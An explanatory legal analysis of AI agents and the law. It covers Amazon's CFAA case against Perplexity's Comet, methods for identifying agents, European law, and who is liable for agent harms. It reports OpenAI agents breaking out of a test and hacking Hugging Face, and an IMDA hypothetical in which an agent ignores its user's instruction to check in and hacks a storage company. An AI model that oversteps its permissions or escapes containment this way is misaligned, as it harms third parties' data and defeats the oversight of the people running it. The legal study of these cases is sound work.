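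On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction (a temporary order that applies while a case continues) barring Perplexity's Comet from the password-protected parts of Amazon's store, according to Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026). Chesney called the question close but thought Amazon would probably win. Her main reason, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), was that Amazon had not authorised Perplexity and a customer's permission couldn't replace Amazon's.

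The order never took effect. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, put it on hold during Perplexity's appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

At the June hearing, the judges struggled to find the right comparison. According to a report on Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then entered Amazon's computers. Judge John Hinderaker said the CFAA, which dates from 1986, was "not really built" for AI.

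On August 4, the court cancelled the injunction. It relied on an earlier Supreme Court ruling that accessing a computer means entering it or a particular part of it. The CFAA punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person or a company. The Assistant is neither, so it can't break the law itself. Perplexity can, but receiving screenshots and sending back instructions did not count as entering Amazon's servers. The court concluded that the user accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help. The California claim failed for the same reason.

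The judges also relied on a rule that courts should read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. The CFAA uses the same words for lawsuits and for prosecutions. If Perplexity had broken it, a customer who helped by asking the Assistant to buy a charger might have committed a crime too. The court doubted that Congress had intended this.

Amazon's evidence of harm didn't persuade the court either. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product, but the judges thought customers would blame the Assistant for that. The judges also found little evidence of a security risk.

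Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the Assistant "uniquely reckless" (Law360, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*, 2026). The court refused on September 10 (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026), and the case returned to Chesney's court.

On September 21, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*. The new complaint relies more on contract law than on hacking law. Still, if Amazon could prove that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's, that would undermine the main factual basis of the August ruling.

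### Why Facebook won a similar case

Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit decided in 2016. Power Ventures ran a website that brought a person's social media accounts together. With users' permission, it entered their Facebook accounts and sent promotional messages to their friends. Facebook ordered it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power Ventures switched to new ones. The court held that Power Ventures had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after the order, even though users had given permission.

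The court compared this to a bank's safe deposit box. A customer can lend a friend the key, but if the friend arrives with a shotgun, the bank can still ban the friend from the building.

Like Power Ventures, Perplexity had the users' permission, received a clear demand to stop, and continued despite technical blocks. But in August the judges found two differences. First, the 2016 decision was mostly about authorisation, and the earlier court had assumed, without examining the point closely, that Power Ventures accessed Facebook (Ropes & Gray, 2026). Second, Power Ventures' own systems caused messages to be sent on Facebook, while Amazon's servers dealt only with the user's browser.

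The judges also considered a 2022 case about BrandTotal, whose browser extension passively collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user. A lower court had found that the extension didn't access Facebook's servers. The Assistant does more, since it clicks and buys, but the judges treated it similarly because Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

This distinction follows the wording of the law, but it makes less sense as a way of deciding who is responsible. Perplexity's servers choose each click, and Amazon receives the same order for the charger, whether the request comes from the user's laptop or from Perplexity's data centre. A provider might therefore avoid liability under the CFAA by moving part of its software onto the user's computer, without changing what the agent does.

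### What the court left open

The judges wrote that they were not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They decided only that Amazon was unlikely to prove access on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that they did not decide whether Perplexity had authorisation or whether Amazon had proved its $5,000 loss. The judges also said that a provider with more control over its agent might count as accessing a website itself.

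The ruling may not protect a more autonomous agent either. Comet's Assistant looks for a charger when the user asks for one, but an always-on assistant might detect that the user's charger is failing and start shopping unprompted. It would then be harder to say that the user had intentionally accessed Amazon.

The location of the browser could matter even more. Muse and dots run on cloud computers, so their requests to Amazon don't have to pass through a user's device. Wilson Sonsini advises providers to avoid connecting their own computers directly to the websites their agents use, but Muse and dots need such connections to keep working when the user's laptop is closed.

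Meta and OpenAI could reply that each cloud computer operates on behalf of one user, and that this user is the one accessing the site. Courts have accepted a similar argument in copyright law. In the 2008 *Cablevision* case, an appeals court held that customers made the copies when they pressed "record" on a remote video recorder, even though the cable company owned the equipment and kept it in its own building.

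Amazon could also bring other claims. The Ninth Circuit said its ruling did not stop Amazon from setting terms for its customers, and it did not consider tort claims, which are lawsuits over wrongs other than breach of contract. Amazon might claim, for example, that Perplexity wrongly induces customers to break their agreement with Amazon. It could also claim that the Assistant interferes with its servers, but California courts have required proof of actual damage or disruption for such claims since 2003. A library whose website crashed under automated visits would have a much better claim than Amazon, whose servers can handle the extra traffic.

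These other claims mattered in an earlier dispute between LinkedIn and hiQ, a company that copied public LinkedIn profiles. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit agreed with hiQ that the copying probably didn't violate the CFAA. But according to Ropes & Gray, a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by copying profiles and using fake accounts. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment against hiQ and a permanent ban.

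### Does protecting the provider expose the user?

In comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who studies the internet, raises the problem that if the user is the one accessing Amazon, Amazon's remaining claims may be against the user. The court wanted to protect customers from prosecution, but its reasoning makes them the obvious people to blame if a later court finds the access unauthorised.

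A shopper is unlikely to face a criminal case, because Amazon has given that person an account and the Supreme Court has ruled that using permitted access for a forbidden purpose isn't hacking. A claim for breach of contract is more likely. Amazon probably wouldn't gain much by suing someone over a charger, but it could close the account. A company would have more reason to sue a competitor that used agents to collect thousands of its prices.

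Goldman also compares the case with a 2007 dispute over tickets for a Hannah Montana tour. As he interprets it, the company RMG gave ticket brokers software for buying scarce tickets and helped them avoid Ticketmaster's blocks. Ticketmaster won against RMG itself. Goldman asks whether Amazon might win against Perplexity under other laws, or whether the new ruling means Ticketmaster should have sued only the brokers. He expects courts to examine closely how much each provider helps its users. He warns of inconsistent decisions and expensive lawsuits, because providers won't know in advance how much help makes them responsible.

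### The case for letting the owner decide

Website owners have a serious security reason to object to agents. A shop looks for stolen accounts partly by watching for unusual behaviour, such as very fast clicks or a purchase from a new location. It can confuse a customer's agent with a thief's software, especially if the agent hides what it is. The shop also can't check how the agent's provider stores passwords or whether a malicious web page has taken control of the agent.

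Agents can also impose costs on people who never agreed to deal with them. If an agent misunderstands a request and orders the wrong size, the shop has to process the return. A small organisation may have to pay for extra server capacity to handle traffic from agents.

Amazon also argues that a business should be free to choose who sells its products and how. Constantin reports that after Amazon blocked Muse in September, its spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which should "respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". A restaurant may lose a customer if food arrives cold, even if the delivery app caused the delay, so it has a reason to refuse to work with the app.

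Amazon may have motives besides security and service. SiliconANGLE noted that Amazon could lose tens of billions of dollars in advertising revenue if agents replaced the people who look at its pages. Amazon also has its own AI shopping assistant.

### The case for letting the user decide

People already use software to help them on websites without asking the owner. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari, which can fill in an address and card details at checkout. Amazon replied that an agent does much more than display a page, and that Perplexity had described the Assistant as behaving like an efficient human shopper. This difference is real, but it doesn't obviously help Amazon, because a person who can't use a mouse may need software that navigates and clicks for them.

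Perplexity also argued that Amazon was trying to stifle competition so it could promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins (2026), in *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). A shopper might want an agent that compares prices across several shops and ignores sponsored results. If every large shop could ban outside agents, shoppers might have to use one that the seller controls. Agent providers can have conflicts of interest too, as Meta does with its planned fee on Muse purchases.

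Civil liberties groups were mostly worried about the CFAA itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, joined Firefox maker Mozilla in supporting Perplexity. The judges drew on EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) to describe how the Assistant works. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University, and the American Civil Liberties Union filed another brief together. In the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* (2026), its lawyer Jake Karr said that computer crime laws shouldn't penalise tools that automate people's access to their own information. The institute pointed out that journalists and researchers also need such tools to study what online platforms show people.

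The argument against using criminal law is the most convincing of these. Under Chesney's reasoning, a website owner could make using an ordinary browser feature a possible federal crime by sending the browser's maker a letter. But that doesn't mean agents should be able to hide what they are, since owners can reasonably want to know when software is operating a customer's account.

### Can a website tell which agent is visiting?

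A robots.txt file can name particular automated visitors and the pages they should avoid, but it works only if the visitor reads and obeys it. The 2022 internet standard for these files states that they are not a form of access authorisation. In November 2025, Amazon added two OpenAI programs to its file, including ChatGPT-User, which fetches live pages to answer users' questions. eMarketer's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that the listing is not legally binding.

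Companies also disagree about whether robots.txt applies to agents. Search engines have followed the file for decades when they crawl the web, but Google says its programs generally ignore it when a user has asked for a page. A website owner who bans "all bots" may therefore still receive visits from programs that their makers regard as acting for a person.

The user-agent string is a more direct way to identify an agent, since the browser sends it with every request. A website can block any request labelled "ChatGPT-User", for example. But the sender writes the label, and changing it usually takes one line of code. A dishonest agent can call itself Chrome, and a data thief can call itself ChatGPT-User to get into sites that allow OpenAI's agents. The label therefore only helps an owner manage visitors that identify themselves honestly.

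Cryptographic signatures can solve the impersonation problem. The provider creates two linked keys, keeps one secret, and publishes the other at a web address it controls. The agent's software signs each request with the secret key, and the signature covers the website's name and an expiry time. The website checks the signature with the public key. Someone who copies the label but doesn't have the secret key can't produce a valid signature, and a signature copied from one site won't work on another.

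The best-known version is a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent began signing its requests in 2025, and Cloudflare checks such signatures for its customers. Visa has used the same method to build a system for shopping agents. Amazon's cloud division also began offering signed requests in 2025 to customers who run agents, partly so that the agents would face fewer tests to prove they were human.

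A valid signature shows that the request came from someone who holds the provider's secret key, but not who the user is, whether they approved the purchase, or whether an attacker has misled the agent. Linking a signed request to a responsible person requires further records. An agent can also leave its requests unsigned, so a missing signature doesn't show that the visitor is human. If an agentic browser such as Comet stored a shared secret key on every user's computer, someone could extract the key and sign requests from other software.

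Signatures can't settle the disagreement between Amazon and Perplexity, because a website can use an agent's signature either to admit the agent or to block it. Providers have little reason to sign requests to websites they expect to block their agents.

Amazon's dispute with Meta shows the same problem. Amazon asked Meta to remove its store from Muse, and began blocking the agent on September 20 after Meta declined, according to Bishop's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* (2026). Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details, while Meta says Muse can't see people's passwords. Users who sent Muse to shop on Amazon got a notice that an unauthorised agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed". Amazon also plans to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's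 *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026).

### How European law differs

The Ninth Circuit's reasoning might not hold in the UK, where the Computer Misuse Act 1990 has broader wording. A person can commit an offence by causing a computer to perform any function in order to gain unauthorised access, or to enable someone else to gain it. A provider whose servers send a browser instructions on what to click arguably causes a computer to perform a function, even if those servers never contact the website. But a prosecutor would still have to prove that the access was unauthorised and that the provider knew this.

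EU law is narrower in one respect. A 2013 directive requires member states to punish illegal access when someone gets past a security measure, but it says that breaking a website's terms shouldn't be enough on its own for criminal liability. Owners can still use contract law. In a 2015 case between Ryanair and a flight comparison site, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a website's owner can restrict by contract the use of a database that neither copyright nor database right protects.

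German courts have also considered a case much like Amazon's, in which an airline objected to a travel portal that automatically searched its website and booked flights for customers. In 2014, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that ignoring the airline's terms was not in itself unfair competition, but suggested that getting around a technical barrier could be. Under that approach, Amazon's blocks would matter more than its terms.

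Robots.txt can also have more legal force in the EU. Companies there may generally copy publicly available works for automated analysis unless the owner has objected in a machine-readable form, and a robots.txt file may count as such an objection. This helps a publisher that wants to keep its articles out of a training dataset, but does much less for a shop that wants to stop an agent from buying a charger.

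Europe has settled a similar dispute in banking. Banks objected to apps that used customers' passwords to read their accounts or make payments. Under EU rules fully in effect since 2019, a bank must let a licensed company read a customer's account or make payments from it if the customer agrees, even if the bank has no contract with that company. The company must identify itself to the bank with a digital certificate, and the bank can refuse access only for good reasons, such as suspected fraud. A similar rule for shopping would let Perplexity's customers use the Assistant on Amazon, but Perplexity would have to identify the Assistant to Amazon.

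## Who is legally responsible when an agent causes harm?

The law can't hold an AI agent responsible for harm it causes, so it holds a person or a company responsible. The victim usually has the best chance of winning a claim against whoever put the agent to use, such as an airline whose website chatbot gave a wrong answer. Claims against the company that trained the model are harder to win, and a criminal conviction is harder still when nobody intended the act. Courts have decided very few cases about agents, so most answers come from older decisions about simpler software.

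### Why the word "agent" misleads

Only a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation such as a company, can owe a duty or pay damages, so an AI agent cannot. Solicitors Journal found no court decision directly on who is liable for an AI agent's acts, but concluded from earlier cases that judges look to the people and companies behind software when deciding who is responsible.

In law, an agent is a person who agrees to act on behalf of someone else, the principal, and under the principal's control. An estate agent, for example, owes a homeowner loyalty and care, and an agent who secretly takes money from a buyer may have to compensate the homeowner. Software can't agree to anything, owe loyalty or pay compensation. The *Restatement of Agency*, a summary of the law that American courts often follow, therefore treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it.

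This question matters most when an agent does work that an employee used to do. Under a rule called vicarious liability, employers must usually pay for the wrongs their employees commit at work, even if the employer did nothing wrong. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law, published a legal statement called *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (Lavy, Munden and colleagues). It concluded that nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system is not a person who can commit a wrong. Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* explains that an employer can still be vicariously liable for an employee who misuses AI.

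If an agent sends a customer's file to a stranger, the customer may have to prove that the firm itself was careless in choosing, setting up or supervising the agent, whereas if a clerk sends it, the customer has to prove only that the clerk was careless.

An exception applies to duties that an organisation can't hand over, such as a hospital's duty to treat patients safely. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the UKJT thinks an organisation with such a duty is likely to be liable for harm that AI causes, even if using the AI was not negligent. Schools can owe these duties too. In 2013 the UK Supreme Court held that an education authority could be liable for the negligence of contractors who ran a pupil's swimming lesson.

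### Contracts that an agent makes

A company can't usually escape a contract by proving that no human saw it. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers contracts made by an "electronic agent", which it defines broadly enough to include modern AI agents, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Such a contract is valid if the software's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". Nearly every US state also has a law under which two programs can make a contract even if no person knew about it at the time.

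The word "attributable" is open to dispute when an agent ignores its instructions. Courts may borrow from the law of human agents, which distinguishes what a principal (the person or business the agent acts for) allowed from what the principal led others to believe it had allowed. If a shop gives its agent the login for its account with a supplier, the supplier can reasonably assume that orders from that account are genuine. The shop might then be bound by an order over $1,000 even if it had privately told the agent never to spend more than that.

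A company may still get out of a contract if the other side knew the company was making a mistake. This rule is hard to apply when both sides use software, as in the 2020 Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*. A fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange led B2C2's trading program to sell Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine wanted the trades reversed. The majority asked what B2C2's programmer had known when writing the program, found that the programmer hadn't known of the mistake, and enforced the trades. The dissenting judge asked whether any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have recognised a gross error.

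*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), returns to the case and reports the views of more than 20 lawyers, officials and academics. B2C2's program followed fixed rules, so the court could learn something about the trades from what its programmer knew. An AI agent, however, may do things its programmer never considered. The dissenting judge's test would suit agents better in this respect, but businesses would find it harder to predict which of their contracts a court would enforce.

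Some US laws also protect people who make a mistake while dealing with a company's software. In most states, someone who types 500 instead of 50 on a shop's website can cancel the order if the site gave them no chance to correct the number, provided they act promptly and return the goods. This protection covers an individual's own error, so it probably wouldn't help a company whose agent typed the extra zero.

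### Responsibility for what a system says

In the best-known case about a chatbot's mistake, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, after his grandmother died in 2022, that he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The airline's policy didn't allow this, and Air Canada refused the refund. When Moffatt took the case to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, the airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

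The tribunal called this argument "a remarkable submission". In 2024 it held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay him about C$812, including interest and fees. Other courts don't have to follow a small-claims tribunal, but the UKJT reached a similar view: a company will generally be liable for careless false statements by a chatbot it presents as speaking on its behalf.

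A German court in Munich went further on May 28, 2026, holding Google directly liable for false claims in its AI Overviews, the written answers at the top of its search results. It also temporarily banned Google from repeating the claims, which linked two publishers to scams. Neither publisher had used the system. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) describes one as a publishing house falsely accused of running subscription scams under changing names.

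Search engines in Germany normally have some legal protection when they list other people's pages. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the court refused to apply that protection to Google's AI Overviews because they use their own wording, some of their claims appear in no source, and victims would otherwise have had no legal remedy. The court also rejected Google's argument that users should check the answers themselves, according to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026). Google announced an appeal, and Security Management quotes the company as saying the decision was "not yet final".

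Agents also write their own messages and can send them to strangers. In the Toronto keyboard sale, Muse falsely told the buyer that the seller, Matt Robb, was there. The buyer would probably have had a better claim against Robb than against Meta, because the messages came from Robb's account. The buyer's best argument would be that Muse had agreed to a pickup in Robb's name and Robb hadn't kept the agreement. The false message would be a weaker basis for a claim because it came after the buyer had already made the trip. The buyer lost an hour to driving, which is too little to justify a lawsuit.

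### When carelessness is enough

A victim who has no contract with the people behind an agent will usually have to sue for negligence. The victim must show that the defendant owed them a duty to take reasonable care and failed to do so, and that this failure caused harm of a kind that a reasonable person could have foreseen.

According to Whittaker, the UKJT expects a careless user of AI to be liable for foreseeable harm. It also thinks a developer that builds an application for one narrow purpose is likely to be liable. A company that trains a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it couldn't foresee, because it has little idea what customers will do with the model.

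IMDA's group tested these rules on an imaginary case. Alice asks her personal assistant to book a popular class as soon as booking opens at midnight. The agent needs a document with her card details, but the company that stores it is down for maintenance. Alice has told the agent to check with her before any high-impact action. The agent reasons that she is asleep and the class may fill up, so it hacks into the storage company's servers. The hack causes further disruption and exposes other customers' documents, and some of those customers have their identities stolen.

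A court might decide that the assistant's provider owed the other customers no duty, since a duty to them could imply a duty to almost everyone. Even if it did owe them a duty, the provider might have tested the agent properly and still missed this behaviour. Alice did roughly what a sensible user would do, unless the law requires her to stay up and watch the agent. The tool that clicked and typed for the agent worked as intended. Everyone may have taken reasonable care, in which case nobody would have to pay.

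Foreseeability is the hardest part of the case. Courts generally ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the type of harm, not the exact way it happened. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers had left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and an explosion badly burned him. Nobody could have predicted the explosion, but burns from a lamp were foreseeable, so he won. By the same reasoning, a company that runs a trading agent should foresee that it might lose people money, even if nobody expected it to steal from other accounts.

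Members of the group disagreed about whether this reasoning would help Alice's victims. Some thought hacking was too extreme a step to be foreseeable from an assistant that books classes. Others replied that everyone knows agents behave unpredictably, so unpredictable behaviour is itself foreseeable. That argument became stronger when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two months after the paper appeared in May 2026. A provider would now find it harder to argue that nobody could foresee an agent hacking past an obstacle.

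In negligence cases, English and American courts readily compensate people for injuries and damaged property, but they are much more reluctant when the only loss is money. Many mistakes by agents cause this kind of loss, because agents mostly book, buy, pay and send messages.

### How the British and Singaporean papers differ

Both papers, neither of which is binding on a court, conclude that contract law and negligence can deal with many cases. The UKJT is more confident. It says that finding out why an AI system did something is no harder than the problems courts already solve in other fields. For example, when several parties each carelessly contributed to one harm, English courts can sometimes hold a party liable because it "materially contributed", even if the victim can't prove that the harm would have been avoided without that party's mistake. The UKJT sees no reason in principle why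 this couldn't apply to AI.

Some members of the Singapore group thought agents posed a much greater problem of proof. A victim may need to know whether the harm came from the model's training, the provider's software or the user's prompt, and the companies being sued usually hold the evidence. Agents built on reasoning models can explain their choices, but the explanation may not match what produced the action. The group also considered strict liability, which makes a defendant pay without proof of fault, but didn't agree on it.

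The papers differ partly because the UKJT was describing existing English law on AI in general, while IMDA's group asked specifically about agents and explored possible changes. The UKJT also has a reason to present English law favourably, since its job is to promote that law. IMDA's doubts are probably the better guide for an ordinary victim, who has to pay for lawyers and experts before any court can apply those flexible principles.

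### When a software vendor takes over a decision

In *Mobley v. Workday*, an American court had to decide whether a software vendor could be liable to people who were not its customers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through systems that Workday ran for employers and never got one. He sued Workday rather than the employers, claiming that its screening software discriminated by race, age and disability.

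Workday argued that it was only a software supplier. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco let the case continue because US discrimination laws also cover an employer's "agents". If employers had handed Workday the job of rejecting applicants, Workday could be their agent in the legal sense. She contrasted this with a spreadsheet that sorts applicants the way an employer has chosen. In May 2025, she also let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over.

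The legal agent in this case is Workday, not its software. The 2024 ruling decided only that Mobley had a valid legal argument, not that the software had discriminated. It depended on the wording of particular discrimination laws, so someone harmed by a shopping agent couldn't rely on it directly. But a provider whose agent screens job applicants or tenants can no longer safely assume that only its customers will be sued.

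### Defective products

Some victims in the European Union will soon find it easier to get compensation. The revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The manufacturer of a defective product must pay for the damage it causes, even if the manufacturer was careful. EU countries must write the directive into national law by December 9, 2026, and it covers products put on the market after that date. If a country misses the deadline, victims there generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company.

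A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect. The directive makes defects easier to prove by letting courts order companies to disclose evidence. A court can also presume that a product was defective if a defect seems likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. A developer may also be liable if another company built its defective model into an agent. The manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, though countries can remove this defence in some circumstances. For agents, this defence could lead to disputes about whether a known tendency to behave unpredictably counts as a known defect.

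Under the directive, people can claim only for death, injury, damaged property and the destruction of data that they don't use for work. Someone could have a claim if their agent permanently deleted their family photographs, but not if it bought the wrong flight, because the only loss would be money. Companies can't claim at all, and an invasion of privacy is not enough on its own for a claim.

The UK has no equivalent rule for software. Its Consumer Protection Act 1987 applies to AI in a physical product, such as a robot, but probably not to an agent that is only software. Whittaker says the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms, intends to review this gap. IMDA notes that Singapore's product liability laws also apply only in narrow situations and don't cover losses caused by AI.

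### Laws against blaming the AI

Since January 1, 2026, a California law, AB 316, has barred companies from using the argument that Air Canada tried. A defendant that developed, modified or used AI that allegedly harmed the person suing can't defend itself by saying that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The law doesn't make companies automatically liable. Baker McKenzie points out that a defendant can still dispute what caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable, and how much of the blame belongs to others. Although a company can't argue that its agent acted alone, it can argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what the agent did. The two arguments may rely on much of the same evidence.

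One of the first legal tests is a lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. On September 29, the legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026) quotes LASST's argument that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". According to *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), the complaint accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer crime law and cites AB 316 to prevent the company from arguing in its defense that the agents did the hacking. OpenAI calls the case "completely without merit".

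AB 316 may help LASST less than it first appears. California's computer crime law punishes someone who acts "knowingly and without permission". AB 316 removes one of OpenAI's defences, but that doesn't prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the break-in. To show knowledge, the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. OpenAI might also argue that AB 316 covers only harm to the person suing, and the models attacked Hugging Face, not LASST. Hugging Face's chief executive has said the company won't take legal action.

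In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents. OpenAI responded that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*).

### Why criminal law fits badly

If a thief tells an agent to break into a company's computers, legal responsibility is easy to assign, because the thief intended the break-in and used the agent as a tool. But in the July incidents, no one had told the models to attack the organisations whose systems they entered.

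To violate the CFAA, the main US hacking law, a person or company must have accessed a computer "intentionally" or "knowingly" without authorisation. A company normally has criminal intent only through the people who work for it. *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) quotes Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, as saying that an agent's intentions would be "pretty hard to attribute to the companies".

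University of Houston law professor Gabriel Weil, quoted in eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, says OpenAI would be liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face, but that the law treats a break-in by an AI agent very differently.

Some lawyers think a company could be liable if its recklessness leads an agent to cause damage. In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) point to a part of the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) that covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They argue that a company might meet this test if it deliberately switched off a model's safeguards, told the model to exploit software flaws, and left it with a route to the internet.

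But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access must still be intentional. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* makes this objection, arguing that the intent must belong to a defendant and that nobody at OpenAI had it.

The earlier cases that Cohen and colleagues cite don't remove the problem, because they involved deliberate acts, while the access in the OpenAI test was unintended. Robert Morris released a self-copying program in 1988 that damaged computers across the United States. He hadn't meant to cause damage, but he had meant the program to enter other people's computers, and an appeals court upheld his conviction. In *Bowen v. Porsche*, a 2021 case about a software update that allegedly damaged car owners' systems, Porsche had sent the update on purpose.

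It is also doubtful that the test was reckless. Above the Law, a legal news site, compares it to a crash test. Developers routinely remove safeguards to find out how well a model can hack, and OpenAI had tried to keep its models contained. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, suggested to Tucker that OpenAI was instead like a tiger's owner who didn't lock the cage. Under that view, OpenAI's responsibility depends on what it knew about the danger and which precautions it took. This is a sensible way to think about negligence, but a failure to take precautions wouldn't prove that OpenAI wanted its models to escape.

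The US government has been cautious so far. A June 2026 executive order told prosecutors to give priority to people who use AI to hack. FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue those who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act", which would exclude a badly run test. But Michael Zweiback, a former federal prosecutor, told Tucker that the Justice Department has laws it could use against a company that tests its agents recklessly, and might decide to make an example of one.

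A second incident could make the company involved look more reckless, because recklessness means ignoring a known risk and the July disclosures made this risk widely known. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record why they reduced any safeguard, how they contained the model and who approved the test. But even a company that ignored the risk completely would have a defence under the current CFAA if it did not intend the access. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed changing this.

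Some crimes don't require intent. Many countries, for example, punish extreme carelessness that kills someone. So prosecutors might find it easier to charge the people who installed an agent if it controlled equipment and caused a death than if it caused a data breach.

### What providers' terms can and can't do

Providers try to settle many of these questions in advance in their terms. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, offers a free toolkit called AgentKit that lets developers give an agent a digital wallet. Coinbase describes the software as experimental and supplies it as is, without promising that it will work correctly. It warns that AI features may produce inaccurate or unwanted results and makes users solely responsible for how they use the toolkit, including its automated features.

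If an agent built with AgentKit sends $5,000 to the wrong wallet, these terms leave the loss with the agent's developer. That developer may have similar terms for its own customers. IMDA's group worried that every company in the chain could disclaim responsibility this way, leaving the whole risk with the end user, who understands the technology least. A cryptocurrency payment may be impossible to reverse, so the user could lose the entire sum.

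The law limits contract terms that exclude liability, especially for consumers. In the UK, a business can't exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and an unfair term doesn't bind a consumer. Even between businesses, a court can reject a standard term that unreasonably excludes liability. The new EU directive bars manufacturers from using contracts to escape liability for defective products.

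Terms also bind only the people who agreed to them. If the $5,000 was meant for a web designer, for example, the customer would still owe the fee, and the designer would not be bound by Coinbase's terms. The designer could also sue Coinbase, but would have to prove that Coinbase owed them a duty and was careless. Coinbase's warnings might help it show that it acted reasonably, so the claim could fail even though the terms don't apply to the designer.

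Some contracts contain an indemnity, a promise by the customer to repay the provider if someone else sues the provider. If a third party then wins against a large provider, the small business that used the agent ends up paying.

### One extra zero and one published address

A small lamp shop uses an agent to order stock and answer online reviews. The owner asks it to order 50 lamps at $20 each, and it orders 500. A customer then complains in a public review that her parcel is late, and the agent replies with her order details, including her home address. She had moved there to escape a violent former partner, so she spends $2,000 on a hotel and new locks.

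Suppose a shop's AI agent orders 500 lamps for $10,000 when the shop wanted 50. The supplier has a strong claim against the shop for the full amount, because the order came from the shop's account and US law doesn't invalidate a contract just because software made it. The shop could argue that the supplier must have noticed the mistake. In a 1939 English case, *Hartog v Colin and Shields*, sellers accidentally priced hare skins by the pound instead of by the piece, and the court refused to enforce the deal because the buyer must have realised the mistake. The shop's argument is reasonable if it has ordered 50 lamps every month for years, but weak if its orders vary widely or it ignored a confirmation email that said 500.

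The supplier might take back the extra 450 lamps for a 15% fee, or $1,350. The shop would then ask the agent's provider for that money. If the provider's terms limit its liability to one year's fees and the shop pays $30 a month, the shop can recover at most $360. The shop has no contract with the company that trained the model, and a negligence claim against that company would probably fail because the shop has lost only money.

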